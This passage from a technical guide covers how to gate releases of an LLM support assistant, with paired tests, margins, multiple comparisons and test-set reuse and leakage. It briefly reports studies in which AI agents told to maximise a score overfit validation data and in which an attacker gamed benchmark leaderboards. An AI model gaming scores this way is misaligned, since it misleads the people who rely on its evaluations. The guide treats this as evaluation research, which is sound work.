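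The labelled data gave a warning sign in Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The shop's judge has a J of 0.77, much better than either, but the shop would need to check that its J is similarly high for each version. In mathematics, J was moderate for both models and the difference between them could have been chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were practically equal.

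Fiedler therefore recommends separate expert labels for each model and found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested. In biology, PPI++ did identify the better model, but it put Gemma's lead at about 15 points instead of 5. So the shop's experts should label replies from both versions 12 and 13, preferably to the same messages and without knowing which version wrote each reply. This doubles the work, but labels left over from version 12 are not enough because they do not show how the judge scores the new model's replies.

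## Deciding whether a version passes

Scoring gives the shop each version's failure rate and a list of the replies that failed. To turn these into a release decision, the team needs gates, which are the conditions a version must meet to pass. It should write them down before the replay, just as it writes down its forecasts before the release.

### Three kinds of gate

A fixed threshold applies to the candidate regardless of how well the live version does. For example, the shop might allow at most 12% of replies to fail. A margin gate limits how much worse the candidate can be than the live version, so the shop might allow a failure rate up to 2 percentage points higher. A zero-tolerance gate lists specific breaches, such as telling one customer about another's order, and a single confirmed case blocks the release.

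On the 1,200 core cases, sampled uniformly from the shop's traffic, version 12 fails 96 (8%) and version 13 fails 120 (10%). Version 13 passes the 12% threshold, but releasing it would add about 800 failures a week. A margin gate, which compares the candidate's failure rate with the live version's, can catch that increase. Used alone, though, it would pass a candidate that fails 30% of cases if the live version does the same, and it can't be used for a first release because there is no live version to compare with. The threshold and margin gates both count a leaked address and a missing postage cost as one failure each, so the worst breaches need a separate gate.

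### Airbnb's launch gates

Airbnb has published a real set of fixed thresholds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe how the company replaced its support assistant. In the old system, one large model chose what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model makes the decisions and a smaller one does the writing. The new system had to meet these gates:

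| Measure | Gate |
|---|---|
| Bad replies | at most 1% |
| Correctness | at least 90% |
| Groundedness | at least 75% |
| False positives when offering a ready-made action, such as a refund flow | at most 7% |
| Share of suitable actions found (recall) | at least 60% |
| Response time | 90% of replies within 10 seconds |

The new system stayed within the release thresholds but scored below the old one on several measures when both answered the same 1,000 or so messages:

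| Measure | Old system | New system | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 92.6% | 91.7% | at least 90% |
| Groundedness | 89.8% | 87.6% | at least 75% |
| Style and tone | 76.2% | 68.5% | none listed |
| Repetitive replies | 27.7% | 32.5% | none listed |
| Errors in attributing customer data | 0.1% | 6.2% | none listed |
| Invented actions | 2.1% | 0% | none listed |

The drop in correctness is small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in style is not. Groundedness could have fallen by almost 15 points without failing its gate. The rise in customer-data errors is harder to interpret. In some cases, the reply summarised several facts correctly but cited only one, while in others the model stated a value it had not been given.

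Airbnb had good reasons to go ahead, since the new system no longer invented actions and its decisions were easier to check. But a team that uses fixed thresholds can approve a version without considering what it is giving up. With a margin on each measure, someone would have had to write down that worse style was acceptable in exchange for ending invented actions.

The gates blocked some changes. With one set of instructions, the system found 77.4% of suitable actions, up from 70.5% with an earlier set, but false positives rose from 5.5% to 8.0%, above the 7% limit. Airbnb deployed a configuration that met the limit. A development snapshot passed the correctness and groundedness checks but failed an internal risk gate, so Airbnb did not widen the release.

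### Comparing the versions case by case

The shop has replayed the same 1,200 cases through both versions, so it can compare the results for each case:

| | Version 13 passes | Version 13 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 passes | 1,062 | 42 |
| Version 12 fails | 18 | 78 |

Version 13 got 42 cases wrong that version 12 got right, and 18 right that version 12 got wrong. The difference is 24 cases, or 2.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference. For results that are simply pass or fail, it comes to:

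paired standard error = √[(worse + better)/n − ((worse − better)/n)²] / √n

The standard error is √(0.05 − 0.0004) / √1,200, or 0.64 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points, so version 13 is probably between 0.7 and 3.3 points worse.

A team that ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples would use a different formula, where p₁₂ and p₁₃ are the two failure rates:

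unpaired standard error = √[p₁₂(1 − p₁₂)/n + p₁₃(1 − p₁₃)/n]

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.17 points and a margin of error of 2.3. The interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, which includes zero, so the team would miss the regression. This formula allows for the possibility that one version got harder cases than the other, which cannot have happened here because both versions answered the same messages.

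McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 60 cases whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 9.6, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided form that calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The chance of 42 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 0.13%.

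Kübler and colleagues at Amazon studied whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it worse. In one test, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy. They could not detect the loss when they treated the two scores as independent, but the exact test gave a p-value of 0.000017.

### Setting a margin

McNemar's test can show that a candidate is worse, but a candidate should not pass just because the test finds no significant difference. With 100 cases instead of 1,200 and the same failure rates, the margin of error would be more than 4 points, and version 13's regression could not be distinguished from chance. A rule that blocks only significant regressions therefore gives teams an incentive to test fewer cases.

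A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the candidate is good enough. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the team sets a margin in advance and assumes that the candidate is worse by more than that margin. The candidate passes only if the data rule this out. With a margin of 2 points, the whole interval for the increase in failures must lie below 2. Version 13 fails because its interval extends to 3.3.

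At Airbnb, the share of replies flagged for cancellation or refund risk was 7.6% for the old system and 8.4% for the new one. Zhao and colleagues found no reliable increase in any risk category, but they rightly do not treat this as proof that the systems are equivalent. If the two figures came from separate samples, the true increase could be as large as 2.3 points, and a margin gate of 2 points would have failed the new system.

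The margin also has to suit the number of cases. Suppose a new candidate is exactly as good as version 12, and 5% of cases change result, as they did with version 13. With 1,200 cases and a margin of 2 points, it would pass about 87% of the time. If the shop tightened the margin to 1 point, the same candidate would pass only about a third of the time. The shop would need 4,800 cases to get back to 87% with the 1-point margin.

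### Small losses over many releases

A margin gate can let quality decline over several releases. A candidate whose true failure rate is half a point higher than the live version's would pass the 2-point gate about two-thirds of the time. If it passes, it becomes the live version, and the next candidate is compared with a slightly worse version. Six such releases would raise the failure rate from 8% to 11%, or 1,200 more failures a week.

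*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. In its model, a new prompt must raise the average score by a set amount, and no task category may score more than a set tolerance below a reference level, called the anchor. If the anchor is always the current prompt's score, losses can add up over successive updates until a category has lost most of its score. If the anchor is the starting score or the best score so far, the total loss stays within the tolerance plus twice the measurement error, however many updates the system accepts.

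They also tried this with a language model that edited prompts for reasoning tasks. Without an anchor, a category got worse at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. The damage was never visible in the final prompt, so a check at the end would have missed it. With either fixed anchor, this happened in none of the 30 runs, although stricter anchors let fewer updates through. The tasks were very different from customer support, but losses accumulate by the same arithmetic.

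The shop can keep version 12's replies and compare every later candidate with them as well as with the live version. If the returns policy changes, the team must score the old replies again under the new rules or choose another version's replies as the fixed reference.

### Breaches too rare to appear

Suppose neither the judge nor the experts find a severe breach in version 13's 1,200 core replies. The zero-tolerance gate lets it through, but the true rate may not be zero. If a breach occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

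upper limit = 3 / n

For 1,200 cases the limit is 0.25%, which is 100 conversations a week in this shop. To lower it to 10 a week, the team would need 12,000 cases without a breach. These limits also assume that the judge catches every breach, which no judge does.

A breach that happens in 20 conversations a week has a 55% chance of not appearing in the core cases. The shop therefore needs extra cases designed to provoke each named breach, such as messages from people asking about a partner's order. It should score these cases separately, as with past failures.

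### Running the same case more than once

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so some of the 60 changed cases might have changed even if the shop had replayed version 12 twice. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not fully prevent this. Kübler and colleagues point out that small rounding differences between computers can still change a reply.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of two model families on 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers to each question. A single run missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it had not. The shop can therefore trust the overall difference of 2.0 points more than its list of 42 regressions. Before anyone spends a day investigating one of those cases, the team should run it several more times on both versions.

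Repeated runs also make the average more precise, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variation between cases + variation within a case / K) / n

In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, running each case twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of cases halves the variance. If the team runs 1,200 cases five times each, it should average the five scores for each case before calculating the standard error, because the repeated runs don't amount to 6,000 separate cases. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness to get steadier scores, since the test would then measure a system that customers do not use.

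For refunds and other actions, the shop may want every run to succeed. The pass^k score from τ-bench measures this, but it depends on how the failures are spread across cases. Suppose two versions each fail 10% of the time, so a single run gives them about the same score. In the first, the same tenth of cases fail on every run, so 90% of cases succeed five times out of five. In the second, every case has a 10% chance of failing on each run, so only 59% (0.9⁵) do. The first version has a fault that someone can find and fix, while the second is unreliable on every case.

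### Cases that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that the cases are independent. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, 50 customers may ask nearly the same question, and a version that answers one badly will probably answer most of them badly. These 50 cases, like 40 messages from one trader, contain less information than 50 unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between cases in the same group. On one set of reading questions, many of which shared a passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On another set it was only 10% larger. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports ratios of clustered to ordinary error of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in simulations with increasingly strong clustering.

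If clustering increased the shop's paired error by a factor of 1.4, the margin would grow from 1.3 to 1.8 points and the regression would still be clear. At a factor of 1.6, the margin would be about 2.0 points and the result would be borderline. The real effect is probably smaller, because the shop takes only one message per conversation and the published ratios are for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, difficulty that affects both versions equally cancels out. The shop should still group cases by customer and by known incident and calculate the error both ways.

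### Subjects and languages hidden by the average

A candidate can improve on average while getting worse for some customers. Suppose it raises the failure rate by 6 percentage points in the shop's 4,000 weekly conversations about refunds and lowers it by 1 point in the 36,000 about other subjects. Total failures fall by 120 a week, but 240 more refund conversations get a bad reply.

In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Llama model scored 1.6 points higher overall but got worse at physics, and the newer Qwen model scored 2.8 points higher overall but got worse at law. At Airbnb, a smaller share of the new assistant's replies passed customers to a human agent on request, although the overall handover rate hardly changed. In English the share fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.1. In French it fell by 4.3 points, but with fewer than 200 replies in each group, the interval ran from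 a fall of 8.7 to a slight rise. Seven other languages had no assistant traffic in the trial, so the overall figure is no evidence about them.

If the shop tests every subject separately, some will look worse by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and made all six comparisons between them at the 5% level. At least one false difference appeared 19% of the time. If the shop ran ten independent tests at the 5% level, one per subject, a harmless candidate would trigger at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

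The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten subjects would need a p-value below 0.5%. In the simulation, it brought false alarms down to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it applies that limit only to the smallest p-value, then divides the 5% by nine for the next smallest, and so on until a p-value is above its limit. In a real comparison of six models, five of 15 differences looked significant before correction and three afterwards. Both corrections make it easier to miss a real regression.

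Margin gates have the opposite problem. Requiring a candidate to pass all ten makes a good one more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass. With an 87% chance of passing each gate, an equally good candidate would pass all ten only about 25% of the time. The problem is worse for subjects with few cases, since a subject with 60 cases has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

The shop would do better to set margin gates only for overall failures and for a few subjects where it has added cases, such as refunds. For other subjects, an expert can read the replies when a candidate appears to do worse. Trying several candidates on the same test set also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance because it happens to suit that set.

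### An automated gate in use

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on a gate that made its decisions without a person. It tested a marketing assistant that was still in development, with 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. Five measures had fixed thresholds:

- at least 80% of tasks completed successfully;
- context kept in at least 90% of research conversations with earlier messages;
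- 95% of replies in under 15 seconds;
- at least 95% of safety tests passed;
- sources cited in at least 80% of the answers that needed them.

The software promoted a build that met all five thresholds, marked it for rollback if any measure fell below a critical level, and otherwise held it for a person to examine. For the quality measures, the critical level was 70% of the threshold. Of the 38 builds, the software promoted 36, held none and marked the first two for rollback. In those two runs, only 50% of the relevant answers cited sources, below the critical level of 56%. Without the citation measure, the software would have promoted all 38.

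The gate therefore caught a serious fault at the start, but there is little evidence that it could catch a regression in a previously working version. The thresholds were also loose, since about 92% to 95% of tasks succeeded before the study and a build could lose 12 points and still pass. The set of questions grew from 59 to 133 during the study, so it is hard to tell whether a later drop in success came from harder questions or a worse assistant.

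Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs. This does not show how many faults the gate missed, because the later runs used the same gate. A build that invented product features could pass repeatedly if none of the five measures detected the problem. The assistant also had no outside customers who might have complained.

In a separate check, Maiorano gave a language-model judge 40 individual replies that the automatic checks had passed, and it rejected nine. Some were cut off, some invented features, and others were in the wrong language or avoided the question. This result is better evidence about missed faults than the absence of later rollbacks, but it doesn't estimate the overall miss rate, because the sample was stratified and the judge could be wrong. The missed faults are another reason for the shop's experts to read a random sample of passing replies.

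### Choosing which cases to rerun

A full replay takes time, and having experts read the replies takes much more. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, or the documents undergo a major update. The set is useful as an early check but too selective to estimate an everyday failure rate.

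Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out cases whose results are unlikely to change, since these do not help detect a difference. They could almost halve one large exam set while keeping most of the cases whose results changed. The shop should be careful with this advice, because a case that every version has passed may be the one that checks whether customers can see each other's orders. The team needs that case even if it never fails.

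CASPER is a program that chooses cases according to the change. Muse, Briand and colleagues (*CASPER*, 2026) tested it on a coding agent with 500 software problems. It first divides the problems into groups in which the agent behaves similarly and either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change, it reruns one to four problems from each group, compares the agent's behaviour with earlier logs, and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them.

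Muse and colleagues tested their ranking method on two model changes and two prompt changes. It scored 7.7% to 49.5% higher than a random order on how early the affected groups appeared. However, they reported the best variant of their method for each change, which makes the result look better, and a random order is easy to beat. They tested the method only on software repair, using signals such as which files the agent edited. A version for customer support would need different signals, perhaps which articles the model retrieved or whether it called a refund tool.

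In the same data, one prompt change raised the agent's overall success from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of the 60 groups got worse. CASPER could help a team find such groups sooner and decide which replies the experts should read first. The shop still needs all 1,200 core cases to decide whether a version passes, because a ranking of likely regressions does not give a failure rate.

### Who may override a gate

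Sometimes a team has good reason to release a version that fails a gate. The live version may have a security fault, or the supplier may be about to withdraw the model that version uses. *AppLooper* (2026), which describes a system for building applications with AI agents, separates the automatic checks from the release decision. The checks determine when a version is ready for inspection, and the application's owner decides whether to release it. The owner's checklist includes unresolved problems and known limitations, and labels evidence from simulated users.

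In the shop, the head of customer service could override a margin or a threshold, since they are responsible for the extra failures. The engineers who built the candidate should not have this power. For a named breach such as disclosing customer data, the person responsible for that policy should also have to agree to the override, and the shop should usually fix the fault instead. Anyone who reviews the replies should be able to stop a release until someone has looked at their concern.

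AppLooper's release record contains the agreed requirements, the candidate version, the test results and supporting evidence, the owner's own trial, and the final decision. The shop should add the date it set each gate, the number of cases and the margin of error. If someone overrides a failed gate, the record should name the gate, the person who approved the release, their reason, and any limits on the release. An entry for version 13 might read: "Failures up 2.0 points (0.7 to 3.3), against a limit of 2. Approved as drafts for human agents only, because the supplier is withdrawing version 12's model. Review in two weeks."

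Changing a gate after seeing the results is also an override, and the team should record it as one. If the shop has overridden the same gate in three of its last five releases, either the limit is wrong or people have stopped taking it seriously.

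## How a test set misleads when it is reused

Version 13 failed its margin gate on the 1,200 core cases, so the shop's engineers will probably change it and try again. Suppose they write 50 variants of its instructions, run them all on the same cases and keep the one with the best score. If all 50 are only as good as version 13, each has a true accuracy of 90%, but their measured scores will still differ by chance. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,200), or 0.87 points, and the best of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner should therefore score about 91.9%, 1.9 points too high. Its failure rate would appear to be 8.1%, practically the same as version 12's.

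The 1.9 points assume that the variants' errors are independent, which is not true of 50 rewrites of the same instructions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide the error in a score into a part that all the variants share and a part that belongs to one variant. If the sample happens to contain unusually hard refund questions, every variant scores lower, but this doesn't affect which one wins. Only the separate part does. If r is the correlation between the variants' errors, the winner's excess is on average:

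excess = 2.25 × standard error × √(1 − r)

The case-by-case results of versions 12 and 13 have a correlation (r) of 0.70. Picking the best of fifty variants this closely correlated would inflate its score by about 1.1 points.

That is enough to weaken the gate badly. With a margin of 2 points, a candidate that is really 2 points worse than version 12 should pass about one time in 40. If the engineers make 50 such candidates and submit only the best, it passes about one time in three.

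The shop can overfit its test set even though it has not trained a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same labelled data biases the score, even when the model stays fixed.

### When each change depends on the last score

Engineers usually look at each variant's score and build the next variant on the edits that seemed to help. This can inflate the result much more than writing all 50 variants in advance.

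*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing a test set can inflate a score. The researchers generated records with 10,000 random attributes and labelled each record at random, so no program could predict the labels more than half the time. They put 10,000 records in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout, a set kept back for checking. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout. Each attribute's correlation was slight and accidental, but combining 500 of them raised the score well above 50%. An engineer who keeps a line in the instructions because it gained two cases on the core set does something similar.

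Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely and asks the program for the score of each new model. The program starts with a threshold, such as 3 points, and a budget of corrections. For each question it does the following:

1. If the budget is empty, it stops answering.
2. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout.
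3. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the gap between the two scores with the result.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the shop has a development set and a holdout, and a candidate fails 8.5% of the development cases and 9.3% of the holdout cases. Thresholdout returns the development rate, 8.5%, because the two rates are close. The engineers then tune the instructions until the candidate fails only 5% of the development cases, but it still fails 9.4% of the holdout cases. Thresholdout now returns the holdout rate with noise added, perhaps 9.6%, and uses up one correction. The noise prevents the engineers from working out how the candidate did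 on any single holdout case.

In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the guarantee requires too many cases to be useful to a shop. To answer 50 questions to within 3 points with 95% confidence, allowing for at most one correction, the proof requires about 14 million holdout cases, or almost seven years of the shop's conversations. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiment, and these still prevented the overfitting.

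Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams repeatedly submit predictions to be scored on hidden data. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if it beats the previous best by at least that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best. With a step of 1 point and a best failure rate of 8%, the leaderboard would show 8% for variants that fail 7.6%, 8.4% and 7.3% of cases, and 7% for one that fails 6.8%. The engineers cannot chase differences of a few cases because they never see them. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

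The Ladder is suitable for choosing among variants but not for the release gate. It reports the best result so far, so it would also report "8%" for version 13, and the team would not learn that version 13 is worse than version 12.

### Why image tests survived years of reuse

Researchers have compared image classifiers for many years on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of labelled pictures that are among the best-known tests in machine learning. If reuse were as damaging in practice as in the worst case, these tests should have stopped working long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original methods as closely as they could.

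Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But if reuse had caused the fall, the later models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests, should have lost the most. They lost the least. Each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little sign of severe overfitting, according to Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

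Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the possible explanation that successful methods are short to describe and so cannot contain much information about a particular test set. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, then compressed each agent's method into a prompt of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A new agent given only this prompt and the training data largely matched the original results. The agents also did as well or better when told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, rather than its exact score.

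The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases where an agent set a new record, its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on unseen data. These gains disappeared when the method was passed on in a short prompt. By the same reasoning, a general rule such as "check the delivery date before discussing a return" is unlikely to overfit the shop's test set, while forty exceptions copied from forty failed cases probably will.

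This is reassuring about comparing versions, but less so about small differences. The original image tests contain 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, and scores on them rose by many points. The shop has 1,200 core cases and worries about differences of 2 points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of developers tuning every model in a comparison on the test itself.

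### Small test sets and many scores

The evidence for prompts is much less reassuring, mostly because teams tune them on so few cases. Hu and Tang had small open models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, proposing four rewrites per round and keeping a rewrite if it scored better. They then checked the results on 600 unseen cases. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

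They found the same problem with GEPA, the program that Nubank used to tune its judges. With 16 selection cases, GEPA produced these gains:

| Task | Gain on the selection cases | Gain on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School maths problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

GEPA still produced a large improvement on the first task, so the optimiser can be worth running even when its own score is badly wrong. Nubank largely avoided the problem by reporting accuracy on conversations it had not used for tuning.

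Reuse can also block good changes. If the live version was chosen partly because of luck on the core set, its score there is too high, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. The shop would see a series of candidates fail the gate on the core cases but do at least as well as the live version on new ones.

The number of scores matters too. The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record on a single measure. The shop has six scores and many subjects, so almost any variant will be the best on some score for some subject. Allouah and Duchi proved that, in the worst case, the number of test examples needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four public LLM benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit chance. In one setup, the leaderboard showed task-by-task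 results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. The attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. An honest support team would not submit variants this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how much harm ordinary development does.

A stricter approach is to tell the engineers only whether a candidate passed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that does this and also requires stronger evidence as the number of earlier tests and promotions grows. They ran it for 200 rounds on a program that predicts types of forest cover from a table of measurements. Every promotion under their procedure was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of promotions under other methods were not. The final program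 was practically as good as the best alternative.

Under their formula, the smallest improvement that the procedure can reliably detect grows as the set is reused. With the shop's 1,200 cases, 5% of which change result between versions, the first candidate needs a real improvement of about 2.1 percentage points. The tenth candidate, after three promotions, needs about 3.6. The shop could not use the procedure for every edit, and its engineers need to read failures to fix them. It makes more sense to show them everything on one set and only the verdict on another.

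### Leaks into training data, instructions and help articles

A test case leaks when its answer reaches the system under test. The shop's retriever, for example, might search old tickets as well as help articles. If the test case comes from one of those tickets, the system can find the ticket and copy the agent's reply. The shop might also fine-tune a model on old conversations that include the test cases, or on near-copies from customers who asked the same thing on the same day.

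To check whether test cases have leaked, a person can rewrite 50 of the messages with new products, dates and phrasing, keeping the same difficulty. If the candidate fails 4% of the originals and 14% of the rewrites, it was probably exposed to the originals before the test. A retrieval log that lists the test case's own ticket among the sources is more direct evidence.

Questions and answers that have leaked into the instructions are easy to see, but the leak is hard to interpret. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve the instructions of an assistant that answers questions with citations. GEPA learned from 24 questions and used another 24 to choose between versions of the instructions. Copied questions and answers made up nearly half of the winning version. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the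 questions used for choosing but by only 0.079 on 500 unseen ones.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the best of seven prompts on 24 questions with a noisy judge. The copied answers did not cause it, since the score rose by only 0.090 on the questions the optimiser had learned from, and by no more on those whose answers it had copied. For the shop, deleting suspicious lines from the instructions may therefore not correct an inflated score.

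Fixes written for failed cases are the most common leak and the hardest to avoid, because writing them is part of normal work. Suppose the engineers read version 13's 120 failures on the core set and add a line or a help article for 60 of them. If all the fixes work, the failure rate on the core set falls from 10% to 5%. But if most of the fixes each cover only one odd situation, the rate for new customers might fall only to 9%. The fixes are still worth having, but the core set can no longer measure how much they help.

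Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) give an example in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, their paper on a small chat model for Tamil and English. An early version gave no helpline number to users in distress, so they wrote training conversations for this and other failures. On their ten crisis messages, replies with the helpline number rose from none after the second round of training to seven after the fourth. On 50 everyday prompts that had played no part in development, the average number of usable replies was 21.0 before the targeted rounds and 22.3 after, while a control without the targeted data scored 22.0. The everyday set was too small to reveal a modest improvement, but the gain on the crisis messages clearly didn't extend to conversation in general.

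A search for shared text would not have exposed this leak. Kumaresan and colleagues searched the new training data for copies of their test prompts and found none, although some training scenarios closely matched particular test items. Their automatic leak filter also did not cover two translation tests for a time, because a download had failed when they built its index. The shop can check its own filter by planting a test case in the training data and seeing whether the filter removes it.

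### A ledger of what each set has influenced

Kumaresan and colleagues handled these problems by recording how they used each test set. A chart in their paper has a row for each set and a column for each decision. Letters mark where failures on a set led to new training data, where scores on it helped to choose a model, and where it supplied a held-out result. They treat a set with either of the first two marks as a measure of the model they selected, not as an independent test.

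Choosing a model by its score on a test set also counts as using the set, and the figures from one set show why. A judge rated 57 of a model's 100 replies usable, which helped the model get selected for a public preview. When the same judge read the same replies three more times, it accepted 46, 49 and 52.

The shop's ledger for its next candidate might look like this:

| Test set | Engineers wrote fixes from its failures | Engineers chose between variants on it | Use at release |
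|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Yes | Yes | Check for repeated mistakes |
| 600 extra refund cases | Yes | Yes | Find faults, no failure rate |
| 1,200 core cases | No | Yes, 12 variants | Rough comparison with version 12 |
| 1,200 sealed cases | No | No | Final margin gate |

The shop should record the number of variants tested in the ledger, because luck inflates the best score more when there are more variants. It should also record informal uses of the test set, such as an engineer reading ten failures over lunch.

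The Agaram project also had a sealed set, with 100 prompts. The code repository held only their hashes, codes that can confirm a text without revealing it. The team ran no model on the prompts until it had fixed its choice. A judge then preferred the new model to the preview model by a net 30 points (95% interval 14.5 to 45.0). The lead over another earlier model was only 3 points (−12.5 to 18.5), and a rule written beforehand required a clear win over both. The team released the model anyway and disclosed this, along with two later uses of the sealed prompts that it labels exploratory. The ledger did not stop the team from overriding its rule, but it lets readers see which results deserve the most trust.

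### Correct answers that go out of date

Even a test set that nobody has tuned on becomes outdated when the correct answers change. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and the next candidate comes with updated help articles. In 18 of the 120 refund conversations in the core set, the customer asks for a refund between 15 and 30 days after delivery. The candidate correctly refuses, but these refusals count as failures under the old answer key. They add 1.5 points to its failure rate, which is most of the 2-point margin. The live version still has the old articles, so it passes all 18 cases by promising refunds the shop no longer gives.

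The team would notice that the new failures cluster around one rule and that the replies marked wrong agree with the current article. Each test case should list the articles and rules its answer key depends on, so that when somebody edits an article, the software can flag every affected case before the next replay. The team can then rewrite the key, or keep the old key with the old articles if it only wants to test how well a new model follows a written policy.

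New products cause a different error, which doesn't show up as failures in the test set. If the shop starts selling garden furniture and it soon accounts for 8% of conversations, a test set from the winter will contain no questions about it. A candidate could answer all such questions badly without any change in its score. To detect this, the team can sort a sample of new messages by subject each month and compare each subject's share with its share in the test set.

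### Logged replies that copy the live version

Once agents start accepting suggestions, the log contains more and more text that the system wrote. This matters most if the shop uses logged replies as the standard for judging new ones.

Suppose agents see all 1,200 drafts that version 12 writes for a new test set, and 96 are wrong. If the agents miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues did, they correct 32 replies and send 64 wrong ones, which become answer keys. If version 12 writes the same replies when the shop replays it, it fails only the 32 corrected cases, or 2.7%. A version that makes no mistakes would fail the 64 cases with wrong keys, or 5.3%, twice the failure rate of version 12. If the shop then trains a model on the same log, the new version also learns the old errors.

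To detect the effect, the shop needs to log whether the agent saw a draft and whether they accepted, edited or ignored it. It can compare the versions separately on conversations with and without accepted drafts. If version 12 leads only on conversations where its own draft became the answer key, the lead is probably an artefact. Agents may accept drafts more often on easy questions, so the shop should compare versions within one subject at a time.

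Lists of required points avoid most of the problem if an expert writes them from the policy without looking at the logged reply. The shop can also hide the drafts in a random 2% of conversations, or 800 a week, to keep some replies that agents wrote themselves. If a draft saves an agent one minute, hiding the drafts adds about 13 hours of work a week.

### Wrong answer keys

Some answer keys are wrong from the start, because an expert misread the policy or a program checks the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In those tasks the right outcome was to change nothing, for example because the customer wanted something that the policy forbids, so an agent that never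 replied got the same mark as one that properly refused.

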